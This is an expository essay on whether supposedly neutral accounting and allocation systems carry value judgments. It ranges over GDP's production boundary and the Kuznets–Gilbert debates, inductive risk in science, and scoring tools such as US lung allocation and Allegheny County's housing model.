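# Value judgments in supposedly neutral accounting systems, from GDP and carbon credits to AI allocation

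## What does an accounting system do, and what would make one neutral?

An accounting system is a set of rules that turns events into figures that people can add and compare. Examples include a shop's books; gross domestic product (GDP), which puts a single figure on what a country produces in a year; the greenhouse gas accounts that companies publish; and the scores that some public agencies use to rank people for housing or medical care. People build such systems because nobody can keep thousands of separate events in mind, and because figures let them compare cases they have never seen. Many of these figures influence who gets money, care or credit, so people have long disagreed about whether the rules behind them can be neutral.

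### From events to a total

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat. On Tuesday Ben buys milk, which is an event. He writes "milk, £1.60, Ben" on a list on the fridge, which is a record. The record leaves out most of what happened, such as who drank the milk and whether anyone wanted it. At the end of the month Ana adds up the list and finds that Ben has spent £212, which is a total. Every accounting system turns events into records and records into a total, and it deliberately drops detail along the way so that the total is easier to use than a full account of what happened.

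An allocation system is a procedure, automated or not, that uses such figures to decide who receives a scarce good or burden. In the flat, the rule might be that whoever has spent least does the next big shop. In California, a tool called CalEnviroScreen scores census tracts, which are small areas used by the US census, on pollution and on social conditions that make people more vulnerable to it. Tracts with the top 25% of scores get priority for money from the state's climate investment programme. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) cites an analysis of 2,007 tracts in which this designation increased funding by 104%, or $2.08 billion over four years.

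California could change its scoring method and its funding cut-off independently, and a change to either could cause a tract to gain or lose funding.

### Four choices

The same events can produce different figures, because whoever designs the system has to adopt conventions, which are rules of measurement that the facts alone do not settle and that could reasonably have been different. Some conventions matter to nobody, such as whether the flat's month starts on the 1st or on payday. Others rest on a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good, fair or important. Four choices come up in every system, and the flat illustrates them.

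The *boundary* separates what an account includes from what it leaves out. If the list on the fridge covers only money, Chloe, who buys little and does all the cleaning, appears to contribute least. If it also covers hours of housework, she may appear to contribute most. Both lists can be accurate about what they include.

*Attribution* is the rule for whose account an item is entered in. If the flat's January heating bill is £240, an equal split charges Ana, Ben and Chloe £80 each. A split by floor area charges them £120, £72 and £48, because their rooms measure 20, 12 and 8 square metres. The gas used and the total bill are the same in both cases.

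A *baseline* is an estimate of what would have happened without a change, used to measure the change's effect. Ben turned his thermostat down before Christmas, and his January bill was £240. Measured against last January's bill of £300, he saved £60. But this January was milder, and if the bill would have fallen to £250 anyway, he saved only £10. Ben can only estimate the £250, because a mild January with the old thermostat setting never happened.

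*Weighting* is the choice of rates for converting unlike things into one unit so they can be added. Ben cooks for six hours a week and Chloe cleans for four. Ben does more if every hour counts the same, but if the three agree that an hour of cleaning should count double because everyone hates it, Chloe leads by eight to six.

Public bodies face the same choice about how to combine measures. Le and Espinoza compare CalEnviroScreen with a federal counterpart, the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, which classed a tract as disadvantaged if it crossed any one of eight thresholds, including those for energy, health and housing. A tract that crossed one threshold therefore got the same status as a tract that crossed all eight, whereas a Californian tract's score rises as its burdens increase. Le and Espinoza think this may cause the federal method to underrepresent communities of colour.

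### What an allocation system has to settle

Once the totals exist, someone still has to decide how to use them. *Local Justice* (1992), by the political theorist Jon Elster, examines how institutions make such decisions when they allocate scarce goods and necessary burdens without a market. Roth (1993), reviewing the book, lists some of the cases: who should serve in the army in wartime and who should go home first when the war ends, who should receive organs for transplantation, who may immigrate, and who gets into a particular kindergarten or college. The justice is "local" because each institution chooses principles for the particular good it allocates, and a principle that works for kidneys may not work for kindergarten places. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, adds that a series of decisions can each be locally just but together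 create a problem for one group.

Some institutions allocate goods by lottery or queue, others by quota, age or influence, as when universities favour the children of alumni. Das, a computer scientist, concentrates on principles based on how well off people are, since data and prediction can help most there. Suppose a single number, *w*, measures how well off a person is. Person A's *w* would be 2 without the good and 4 with it, person B's 5 and 9, and person C's 8 and 10. An institution choosing by greatest need picks A, who has the lowest *w* beforehand. Choosing by best outcome, it picks C, who ends up with the highest *w*. Choosing by greatest gain, it picks B, whose *w* rises by 4 while the others' rises by 2.

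All three principles are in use. Most American homelessness services allocate by need, some selective public schools by best outcome, and emergency triage by gain. Das does not think any of them is right everywhere. Transplant waiting lists commonly put sicker patients first, even though overall results might be better if healthier patients got organs earlier. Das's reason is that people would otherwise feel that they too could be abandoned.

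Das then sets out four questions that any allocation system should answer:

1. How do we define and measure desirable outcomes, including fair ones?
2. How do we predict the outcome for each person or household under each possible allocation?
3. How do we find the allocation with the best overall results within the limits that our idea of fairness sets?
4. What incentives does the whole system create, and how could people manipulate it?

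The second question always requires a baseline. For anyone who receives the good, *w* without it has to be estimated, because that situation never happened.

### Three kinds of AI accounting system

The phrase "AI accounting system" covers three different things. The first is a formula that people write in full and software runs. The second is a predictive model that learns from past cases to estimate an outcome for new ones. People choose the outcome and supply the past cases. The third is a language model that reads each item and classifies or scores it directly. Many engineers would not call the first of these AI, but Le and Espinoza count fixed-rule systems as government AI. Such systems are worth including because a fixed formula is the easiest of the three to inspect.

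**A fixed formula.** Donor lungs in the United States go to patients by a formula of this sort. Each candidate gets a Composite Allocation Score for each organ offer, and the candidate with the most points has the highest priority. The weights changed recently. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (HRSA is the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency responsible for the transplant system) gives the shares of the available points before and after:

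| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected one-year survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected five-year survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that narrows the choice of donors (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient access (candidates under 18, past organ donors) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency (distance between hospitals) | 10% | 15% |

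The board of the national transplant network made the change as an emergency action, before the usual process had run. HRSA said in *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* that the change was meant to shorten travel distances, simplify logistics and improve compliance with the policy. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, campaigned to reverse it, objecting that the board had taken points from biologically disadvantaged patients against lung specialists' warnings.

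An invented pair of patients shows what such a change can do. One earns 50 of the 90 points outside placement efficiency and 2 of the 10 points for it. The other earns 45 and 6. Under the old weights the first patient leads by 52 to 51. If both keep the same fraction of each part under the new weights, the second leads by 51.5 to 50.2, though neither patient's health has changed. (The real reform also replaced the distance scale, so actual cases are messier.)

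The original weights came partly from people's preferences. Valapour and colleagues report that the network ran several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices, to set the shares for candidate biology and patient access. The formula also relies on predictions for its two survival components.

**A trained predictive model.** Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one to help decide which homeless people get a place in two supported housing programmes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains how the current version works. A model of this kind has a target variable, the measurable quantity that it learns to estimate, which often stands in for something else. The county's tool has four, each covering the 12 months after a person's assessment:

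- at least one inpatient mental health service paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
- four or more emergency room visits
- at least one booking into the county jail
- any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach workers

The training data include 18,008 assessments from January 2016 to June 2024, or 13,673 for the two medical outcomes, which the county can observe only for people on Medicaid. A separate model predicts each outcome, and a points table turns the four predictions into one score from 1 to 10. The homelessness prediction can earn up to 15 points and each of the others up to 5, so homelessness accounts for half of the possible points. Someone in the top band for homelessness and the 5-to-9 band for everything else gets 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 18 points, the same total as someone in the 5-to-9 band for homelessness and the top band for the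 other three (3 + 5 + 5 + 5). Families who score 7 or more and single people who score 10 are the most likely to get housing.

The county also had to choose a baseline. Housing may itself lower the risks that the models predict, so the analysts trained the models only on people who had not received it and gave extra weight to those who resembled the people who had. The models therefore estimate what will happen to a person who does not receive the county's housing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page since revised, lists the tool as "In Use" and last updated in August 2025.

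The British Department for Work and Pensions uses a language model to sort "whitemail", which is post that arrives on no standard form. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, described in a public record dated November 2025, processes about 25,000 such documents a day. Software turns handwriting into text and strips out personal details. A model called BART then looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, under eight headings such as financial hardship or domestic abuse. It treats each heading as a statement about the letter and estimates whether the text supports it. Nobody assigns weights to particular words; the estimate depends on the model's roughly 406 million learned parameters. A letter with no such sign gets one of nine ordinary labels, such as "change of address", and the counts of labels show trends over time.

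Staff look at the flagged letters and decide whether to step in. The department states that the service does not influence decisions about who is entitled to benefits, so the scarce good at stake is prompt attention from staff.

BART is a small model by 2026 standards, but other public bodies have used newer models for similar work. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that has sorted 200,000 replies to British public consultations into themes. Several language models vote on whether a reply mentions a theme, and the tool then estimates how common each theme is. Nielsen, Møller and colleagues, in *Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1*, report that Statistics Sweden, which produces official statistics, used language models, with human oversight, as one step in assigning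 new industry codes to Swedish firms.

### What "neutral" could mean

People who call a system neutral may mean any of three things. A system is *transparent* if anyone can see its rules and data and repeat the calculation. It is *even-handed* if it works the same way for every case, whoever runs the calculation. It is *value-neutral* if it rests on no value judgment at all, which is a stricter requirement than the other two.

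A system can be transparent without being even-handed. A landlord might post the late-fee rule and a list of every waiver, and still waive the fee only for friends. The lung policy's scoring rules were public, yet in October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in organs that went to patients outside the order set by the scores. Conversely, a lender that runs every application through the same secret formula is even-handed but not transparent, because applicants can't check the calculation.

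Das recalls the committee in 1960s Seattle that chose which patients would get dialysis. It leaned heavily on its members' views of social worth, which favoured the better off. Part of the appeal of an even-handed formula is that its results don't depend on who is deciding, which removes that particular problem.

But a system can be even-handed and transparent without being value-neutral. When the heating bill is split equally, the rule is on the fridge and everyone pays £80 whoever does the arithmetic. The split still rests on the judgment that equal shares are fair, which Chloe, who has the smallest room, might well dispute. Converting miles into kilometres is a better candidate for value-neutrality. The length of a kilometre is a convention, but the conversion doesn't depend on anyone's idea of fairness.

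The claim under test is that an accounting system carries no point of view, and so is value-neutral, as long as its computation is open to inspection.

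## Does it follow from openness that a computation has no point of view?

Anyone who wants to get from "open to inspection" to "value-neutral" needs an argument, and the usual one has four steps:

1. The rules and the data are public.
2. The same data give the same result, whoever applies the rules.
3. So nobody's viewpoint shapes the result.
4. So the result is value-neutral.

Steps 1 and 2, which describe a system as transparent and even-handed, are true of many real systems. Step 3 is ambiguous because "nobody" could mean nobody who runs the calculation or nobody at all, including the people who wrote the rules. Step 2 supports only the narrower reading, but step 4 needs the wider one.

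An even-handed system gives the same figure no matter who applies its rules. But changing one convention may well change that figure, even if the person and the events stay the same and however many people can watch the calculation.

### Two clinics

Suppose a health authority can afford to keep only one of two clinics open. Clinic A would give 100 people 1 unit of benefit each, say a month of good health. Clinic B would give 20 people 4 units each, and all 20 start in far worse health than anyone at Clinic A. Both clinics publish their ledgers, so anyone can check the entries and redo the sums.

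Plain addition gives 100 for Clinic A and 20 × 4 = 80 for Clinic B, so the authority keeps A. But if it thinks a benefit to a badly-off person matters 1.5 times as much, Clinic B's total becomes 20 × 4 × 1.5 = 120, and the authority keeps B. Both calculations use the same patients and recorded benefits, and differ only in the weight given to benefits for badly-off people.

| Weight on benefits to the badly off | Clinic A | Clinic B | Larger total |
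|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | A |
| 1.25 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 100 | 120 | B |

The plain sum of benefits, which people call "unweighted", gives the same answer as multiplying each benefit by 1 before adding. Anyone who wants a single total has to convert a month of health for one person into a month of health for another at some rate, so the authority makes a value judgment when it uses 1 as well as when it uses 1.5.

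A weight of 1 may be the right choice. Classical utilitarians hold that a unit of benefit is worth the same whoever gets it, which is a serious moral position. A weight of 1 is also easy to explain and hard to manipulate. These are good reasons to choose it, but examining the accounts more closely won't persuade someone who thinks a month of health matters more to a person who has had very few healthy months.

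Clinic B closes even if nobody chose the weight of 1, and anyone who wants to justify the closure to its patients will have to argue that their benefits should count at 1. A clerk might add up a column out of habit, so the total may not reflect anyone's conviction. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, similarly points out that a scientist who settles an open question by rolling a die has not obviously adopted any particular value.

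Changing the convention doesn't always change the answer. If Clinic B gave 6 units per person, its plain total would be 120, and Clinic A would rank higher only if the authority gave the badly off a weight below about 0.83, which few people would defend. The dispute over weights would then have no practical effect, and because the ledgers are open, anyone could check this.

### The conditional defence

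A defender of neutrality can accept all of this and make a more careful claim. The analysts said only that if everyone's benefits count equally, Clinic A's total is 100 and Clinic B's is 80, not that Clinic A was better. Their statement has the form "under convention C, the figure is X". It is true whatever anyone thinks of C, and the people who use the figure can supply the convention they believe in.

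Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, worked out a version of this division of labour for science. Jeffrey imagines that a laboratory has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor must decide whether to inoculate a child with it, and a vet whether to inoculate a monkey. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it cannot serve both, because a mistake would be far worse for the child than for the monkey. Jeffrey argues that the scientist should report one probability, and the doctor and the vet should each combine it with their own stakes.

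Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests make it 99% likely that the lot is clean. The vet values a protected monkey at 1 and an infected one at −50. The expected value of inoculating is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, which is positive, so the vet goes ahead. The doctor agrees with the vet about the evidence but values a protected child at 1 and an infected one at −1,000. The expected value is then 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the doctor refuses.

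Betz extends the idea to cases where nobody can give a probability. Scientists can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause so that they no longer assert it. Betz's model is the guidance given to people who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It sorts knowledge into six states, from "poorly known" to a full probability distribution, and assigns a kind of statement to each. The motive is democratic, since elected institutions should set collective goals and a handful of experts shouldn't be able to slip their own into the findings. For the two clinics, such a report would read "A has the larger total if the weight on the badly off is below 1.25, and B if it is above", and supporters of either clinic could agree with it.

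Ernest Nagel's distinction between two things that people call value judgments, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), explains why this works. A *characterising* judgment is an estimate of how far something meets a standard, as when a physiologist decides that an animal is anaemic. This takes judgment because the "normal" number of red blood cells is a bit vague and varies with age and altitude. An *appraising* judgment expresses approval or disapproval, as when the physiologist thinks it a pity that the animal is anaemic. One can make the first without the second. Nagel concedes that words like "cruel" usually express both at once, as does "inefficient" when a physicist says it of a pump. Separating the two may be awkward, but Nagel sees no reason to think it impossible.

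By this test, "at equal weights, A's total is 100" is a characterising judgment and "A deserves the money" is an appraising one. The defence seems right about the first, a conditional statement about as free of values as a conversion from miles to kilometres. According to two well-known objections, values enter even here.

### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. Rudner adds that the usual statistical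 thresholds, such as accepting a 5% risk of error, are customs with no rigid theoretical basis.

The 4 is an estimate of how many units each of Clinic B's patients would gain. If the true figure is 3, even at a weight of 1.5 Clinic B's total is 20 × 3 × 1.5 = 90, and Clinic A wins. An analyst who demands strong evidence before entering a 4 puts Clinic B's patients at risk of losing out by mistake, while accepting weak evidence puts Clinic A's patients at that risk.

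Jeffrey replies that scientists should report the probability and leave the rest to the user. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to announce a probability of 99% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, which takes the same kind of decision. Jeffrey answers that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. But he admits to being in some difficulty. His view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it looks nothing like science as we know it, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without attaching odds to them.

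Nagel instead considers a test in which 3 out of 100 guinea pigs fall gravely ill after eating a new batch of medicine. He agrees that the experimenter who must release or scrap the batch has to weigh lives against money, but argues that a physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake except getting it right. That is a fair point about physics, but when an accounting system's figures determine who gets money, the people who produce them are in the same position as the guinea pig experimenter.

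Heather Douglas has done the most to revive the problem. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work that Betz examines, Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for considering the harm their mistakes could do before they decide what to report. Officials rely on their findings, so if scientists wrongly declare that dioxins cause cancer, regulators will shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly declare that dioxins do not, people will go on being exposed. In Douglas's view, hedging does not remove this duty, because scientists must still judge that their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough.

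Betz replies that one can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", which nobody doubts in practice. "We cannot rule out that the benefit is as low as 3" may be that secure. Steele disagrees in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that advisers have to make value judgments for deep practical reasons, whatever form their reports take.

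Betz seems to have the stronger argument that a safe enough hedge exists, at least where the experts can describe their own ignorance well. But hedging makes the report less useful for deciding. If each patient at Clinic B gains between 3 and 4 units, then at a weight of 1.5 the total lies between 90 and 120, a range that includes Clinic A's 100. The report is honest, but nobody could use it alone to pick a clinic. A ledger column normally has room for only one number, so whoever fills it in has to stop hedging and choose one.

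### Claims that mix fact and value

The other objection would stand even if every estimate were certain. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Psychologists have three main ways of defining well-being: a good balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or functioning well. Choosing one means taking a view on what it means for a life to go well, and more data on commuting won't settle which view is right.

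"Benefit" in the clinics' ledgers is a word of this kind. A month of good health could mean a month without pain, a month when the patient can work, or a month the patient rates as good. Clinic B might be excellent at relieving pain and poor at getting people back to work.

Nagel would put the definition into an "if" clause: "if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes go with less of it". Alexandrova thinks this only moves the value judgment, because somebody still has to decide which "if" clauses are worth investigating. Researchers could use the definition held by the community they study, but members of a community disagree, and any way of resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgment. They could try every definition, but there are far too many, including some traditions' view that well-being is knowledge of God. Or they could leave definitions to philosophers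 or voters and study only the facts.

Alexandrova rejects this last option for two reasons. First, small value judgments come up throughout the research. A psychologist who asks people whether they are satisfied with their lives must decide what counts as a sincere and considered answer, and can't consult an ethicist each time. Second, scientists learn about value from their work. Child psychologists who have seen what orphanages do to young children know something about what is good for a child.

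In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, published in a student philosophy journal, David Holroyd thinks that scientists should use the conditional wording wherever they can. An economist who reports that "class" goes with saving, and means the class people say they belong to, may mislead a colleague who takes class to mean occupation. An "if" clause stating the definition prevents that. But the economist chose the definition partly out of respect for how people describe themselves, and adding the clause doesn't change that. This seems right, since the decision to publish one conditional sentence rather than another usually involves values even though the sentence itself is value-free. Betz would not necessarily object, since he set out to answer only the argument from the consequences of error and says that criticisms based on value-laden concepts need separate treatment.

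A further problem with relying on openness is that people can report a figure "under convention C" only if they can state C, and they don't notice all the conventions they use. Nagel himself said that asking social scientists to state all their value assumptions "verges on being a counsel of perfection". Alexandrova quotes a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" and so saw no convention to disclose. She calls this danger *inattention*, and pairs it with *imposition*, which is measuring people's well-being by a standard they have good reason to reject. She nevertheless thinks mixed claims can be objective if scientists and the public openly examine the value judgments in them.

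### Why an allocation has to drop the condition

Even if the conditional defence worked for reporting, it would not cover allocation. An authority can publish statements about its clinics that are conditional on convention C, but if it closes Clinic B, the clinic is closed whichever convention one accepts.

The reasoning behind a closure has to run something like this:

1. If benefits to the badly off count at 1, Clinic A has the larger total.
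2. Benefits to the badly off should count at 1 in this decision.
3. The authority should fund the clinic with the larger total.
4. So the authority should fund Clinic A.

Statement 1 is the value-free conditional. Statements 2 and 3 are value judgments, and no conclusion about whom to fund follows without them. An allocation system that turns totals into payments treats both as true, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

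In Jeffrey's vaccine case, the doctor and the vet each received the probability and applied their own stakes, so the laboratory could leave the value judgments to them. With the clinics, one authority keeps the figures and makes a choice that binds everyone. A patient at Clinic B who thinks the right weight is 1.5 can redo the sum and get 120, but the clinic will still close. Splitting the money or drawing lots wouldn't avoid the problem either, since someone would still have to judge that it was a fair way to choose.

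A system can contain a value judgment about weights even when the staff who run the ledger add none of their own. Suppose that an elected assembly debates the question, sets the weight at 1, and orders the authority to fund the larger total. The staff then carry out the assembly's judgment, and voters know whom to blame. The defender can reasonably point to this arrangement, which is good and often the best available, but it works because the assembly made the judgment.

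### Solomons and Tinker

Accountants have argued over whether their own profession should be neutral. David Solomons of the Wharton School defended neutrality, and Tony Tinker of Baruch College in New York attacked it. Solomons (1991), in *Accounting and Social Change*, compares accountants to journalists, whose job is to report the news, not make it. In 1978 he had called accounting financial map-making and warned that people would lose faith in it if it were used for anything but measurement, just as drivers would lose faith in speedometers rigged to change how they drive. The chair of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, was still quoting the speedometer comparison in 2003, according to Truth in Accounting's *The politicization of accounting standard setting* (2020).

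Solomons's best evidence is a case in which regulators deliberately distorted the figures. During the American savings and loan crisis, they let sound institutions that took over insolvent ones disguise the shortfall as goodwill, which is an asset. A 1987 law let agricultural banks spread their loan losses over as long as seven years. These practices made weak institutions appear to meet capital requirements, and Solomons thinks this may have made the eventual insolvencies bigger.

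In *Paper Prophets* (1985), which Solomons quotes at length, Tinker argues that accountants can't be independent of what they measure. He says that by valuing things at market prices, they adopt a particular economic theory of value along with its blind spots. People then use their statements to set taxes, wages and public utility prices, which Tinker thinks makes accounting part of the economic exchange. Solomons replies that a telephone also helps people do business, and does so by passing on what they say unchanged.

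The telephone comparison holds for a shareholder reading an annual report, but less well for utilities, where Solomons agrees that accountants' cost calculations help to determine what customers pay. Solomons also grants Tinker's complaint about costs that fall on outsiders. A drinks company that switches from returnable to throwaway bottles passes the cost of disposal to the public, and that cost never appears in its accounts. Solomons attributes the omission to the difficulty of measuring such costs. That may well be the reason, but leaving a cost out of a profit figure has the same effect as entering it at zero, much as adding up the clinics without a weight has the same effect as using a weight of 1.

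Solomons uses the FASB's definition of "neutral", under which information is neutral if it contains no bias intended to produce a predetermined result or a particular kind of behaviour. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards many other countries use, gives a similar definition in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*. There, neutral information has no slant in how the accountant selects or presents it, though it can still have a purpose and influence what people do. The clinics' plain totals would meet the FASB's definition as long as nobody picked equal weights in order to save Clinic A. This is a sensible professional standard, and it comes close to what even-handedness requires, but an account can meet it and still rest on many value judgments.

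Tinker has continued to attack any stronger claim. Tinker and Sy (*Politicisation of the professions*, 2017) argue that refusing to take sides is partisan when it means standing by while an injustice happens. Tinker, Neimark and Lehman (*Falling down the Hole in the Middle of the Road*, 1991) review 30 years of American writing on corporate social reporting and argue that the middle ground moves as social conflicts do, so a position that looks moderate in one decade may not in the next.

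Tinker's own alternative isn't neutral either. Solomons says that Tinker favours a Marxist labour theory of value, and valuing goods by the labour in them is another weighting. Nor does any of this excuse the savings and loan accounts. Every flat map of the world distorts something because the map-maker has to choose a projection, but drawing a road where there is none is worse.

### Why institutions trust figures made by rule

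Even if openness doesn't make a computation neutral, many institutions act as if it did. The historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He describes what is often called mechanical objectivity, which means following rules so strict that they leave little room for judgment. Porter thinks officials adopt such rules mostly because powerful outsiders don't trust officials, rather than because the rules are accurate. An official who can point to a rule and a figure doesn't have to say "trust my judgment". Professions that felt more secure resisted such rules. In the 1850s, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace a skilled actuary's assessment of whether an insurance company was sound.

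Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Its engineers moved towards strict, uniform rules for comparing costs and benefits as railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies challenged their projects.

Alexandrova, citing Porter, explains how people came to link fair procedure with freedom from values. They took a sound procedure to be an impersonal one, which presupposes no particular person's, group's or ideology's point of view. A strict rule does make the calculation impersonal for the person doing it. An engineer who has to follow the manual can't easily favour a friend's valley, and this protects people in the other valleys. But somebody has to write the manual, and in the Corps's case rival agencies, each with its own projects to defend, went on to fight about what the manual should count as a benefit.

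## Who decided what GDP counts, and were the reasons technical?

GDP also has a manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations publishes with four other international bodies. Statisticians in nearly every country work from some edition of it. Economists were arguing about its main choices well before the first edition came out in 1953.

### What GDP adds up

GDP is the sum of the value added by every producer inside a country's production boundary. Value added is what a producer's output is worth minus the goods and services used up in making it. Suppose a farmer buys no inputs and sells grain for £1 to a miller, who sells the flour for £2 to a baker, who sells the bread for £5. Their value added is £1, £1 and £3, totalling £5, the price of the bread. Adding up their sales instead would give £8 and count the grain three times. According to the OECD, value added consists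 of what workers and owners of capital earn.

The production boundary separates the activities that can have value added from those that can't. CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, which reproduces the wording of the 2008 edition, includes anything people supply to others, goods they make and keep, the housing owner-occupiers provide to themselves, and the work of paid domestic staff. OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists activities outside the boundary, including unpaid cooking, cleaning, repairs, childcare and volunteering.

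Suppose two neighbours each look after their own children. Their work adds nothing to GDP. If they instead look after each other's children, and each pays the other 20,000 a year, GDP rises by 40,000, even though the children get the same care and, taxes aside, neither household is richer.

### Kuznets and the purpose of an economy

Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, directed the first official American estimates of national income. The Senate had asked for them because it lacked good figures on the Depression. The January 1934 report showed that national income had fallen by more than half, according to *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012). Kuznets warned in the same report that one can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income (quoted in Johnston, 2024, *Beyond GDP*).

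Kuznets (1946), in *Problems of Interpretation*, explained why even the arithmetic of national income depends on an idea of what an economy is for. Everyone agrees that a total shouldn't include both the cream and the butter made from it, because the cream is used up in making the butter. But the butter is used up too, when a worker eats it and is then fit for another week at the factory. If eating is part of production, the butter is an input like the cream, and national income is only the growth in a country's population, its efficiency and its stocks of goods. Kuznets counted the butter because he took the goal of economic activity to be satisfying people's wants. He thought no other goal was valid in the longer run, but noted that someone who judged an economy by the military glory of the state would need a different definition and get a different total.

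Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of War Output*, had already applied this reasoning to the war. One could hold that the economy still existed to supply consumers, that winning the war had become its main goal, or that the two goals ranked equally. If the economy exists to supply consumers, weapons, like flood defences, protect future consumption, and only net additions to the stock of weapons count. If winning the war is a goal in itself, every shell counts in full.

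Kuznets considered and rejected several ways round this choice. One was to treat war as a natural calamity, but he thought wars came largely from our social institutions. Another was to count the steel and labour that went into weapons, without asking what the weapons were for. But steel is valuable only because of what people make from it, so this amounts to assuming that a tank is worth as much as the peacetime goods the steel would have become.

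Even after choosing a goal, Kuznets got very different figures depending on how quickly he assumed the country would use up its war goods. Both columns below treat these goods as investment on behalf of consumers. In the first, he assumed that the country would use them up evenly over a 30-year cycle ending with the next major war. In the second, he assumed that it would use up perishable items at once and durable ones over ten or twenty years.

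| US net national product, $ billion | Even use over a 30-year war cycle | Use according to type of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 60.6 | 71.7 |
| 1941 | 88.5 | 98.3 |
| 1943 | 150.1 | 133.3 |

The first column grows by 148% in four years and the second by 86%. The gap comes from different guesses about how long war goods last, not from a disagreement about values.

Kuznets had once gone further. In a 1937 passage that Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* reproduces, he wished for estimates that would subtract all spending on armaments as "dis-service rather than service". According to the economist Diane Coyle, this view lost because the president would soon want a figure for what the economy could produce, not one in which extra arms spending looked like a loss of output. By 1945 Kuznets himself thought that an estimate of what the economy contributes to the country's accepted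 goals couldn't ignore a war the country was fighting. But he still held that anyone who estimates national income acts as a "social philosopher", however reluctantly.

### Gilbert's answer

Milton Gilbert directed the Commerce Department's estimates from 1941, and his immediate problem was working out how much war production the country could manage. The White House had proposed defence spending of $56 billion for 1943. Analysts subtracted this from a forecast national income of $110 billion, which left $54 billion for civilian uses. These would apparently have to shrink by a third from their 1941 level of $81 billion.

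Gilbert pointed out that these analysts were subtracting unlike things. The prices the government pays for weapons cover business taxes and the wear on factories, which national income leaves out. Gross national product (GNP) includes both, and it also allows for firms putting off replacing old machines in an emergency. (GNP covers what a country's residents produce anywhere, while GDP covers what anyone produces inside its borders.) Gilbert's group estimated that 42% of the war output needed in 1943 could come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity, and another 48% from cutting private investment and durable consumer goods, leaving only about 10% to come out of other consumption and civilian government.

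This was a good technical argument. Kuznets agreed that the gross total was more useful for analysing wartime policy, though he thought "total expenditures" might be a better name for it.

They disagreed much more about government services. Gilbert classified purchases by the type of buyer, so anything the government bought counted as a final product. He thought this left the least room for subjective judgment, because nobody had to decide whether a purchase was beneficial or necessary. Kuznets replied that some government services are inputs to business, and that under Gilbert's rule more public spending automatically raises measured growth, whether or not it benefits anyone.

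Suppose factories sell $100 million of goods to households and pay a security firm $3 million to guard their buildings. The guards' work is an input, so total output is $100 million. If the city instead taxes the factories $3 million and hires the same guards, total output under Gilbert's rule is $103 million, although the quantity of goods and the number of guards are unchanged.

Kuznets saw the same problem in household spending. A worker's bus fare to his job may be more a cost of earning a living than a pleasure. But he admitted that this reasoning can go too far. If education is only training for a job and a house is only equipment for a worker, nothing is left that people consume for its own sake.

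George Jaszi, who co-wrote a 1948 reply to Kuznets with Gilbert, never accepted that the government provides intermediate services in the disputed sense. In *The Conceptual Basis of the Accounts*, Jaszi (1958) wrote that until one side convinced the other he would keep rereading "The Emperor's New Clothes". He agreed that people use national accounts both to judge how well an economy performs and to study how it behaves, and that these purposes often call for different information. But he didn't think anyone could build a separate system for each, and expected "a somewhat uneasy compromise". He suggested breaking government spending down by function, so that readers who sided with Kuznets could take out what they thought were inputs.

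Clerks can apply Gilbert's rule impartially because they only need to check whether the buyer was the government. They don't have to judge each purchase because Gilbert had already judged that all government purchases should count in full. That may have been the best rule available, since Kuznets's alternative would have required someone to sort police patrols into those that protect families and those that protect warehouses.

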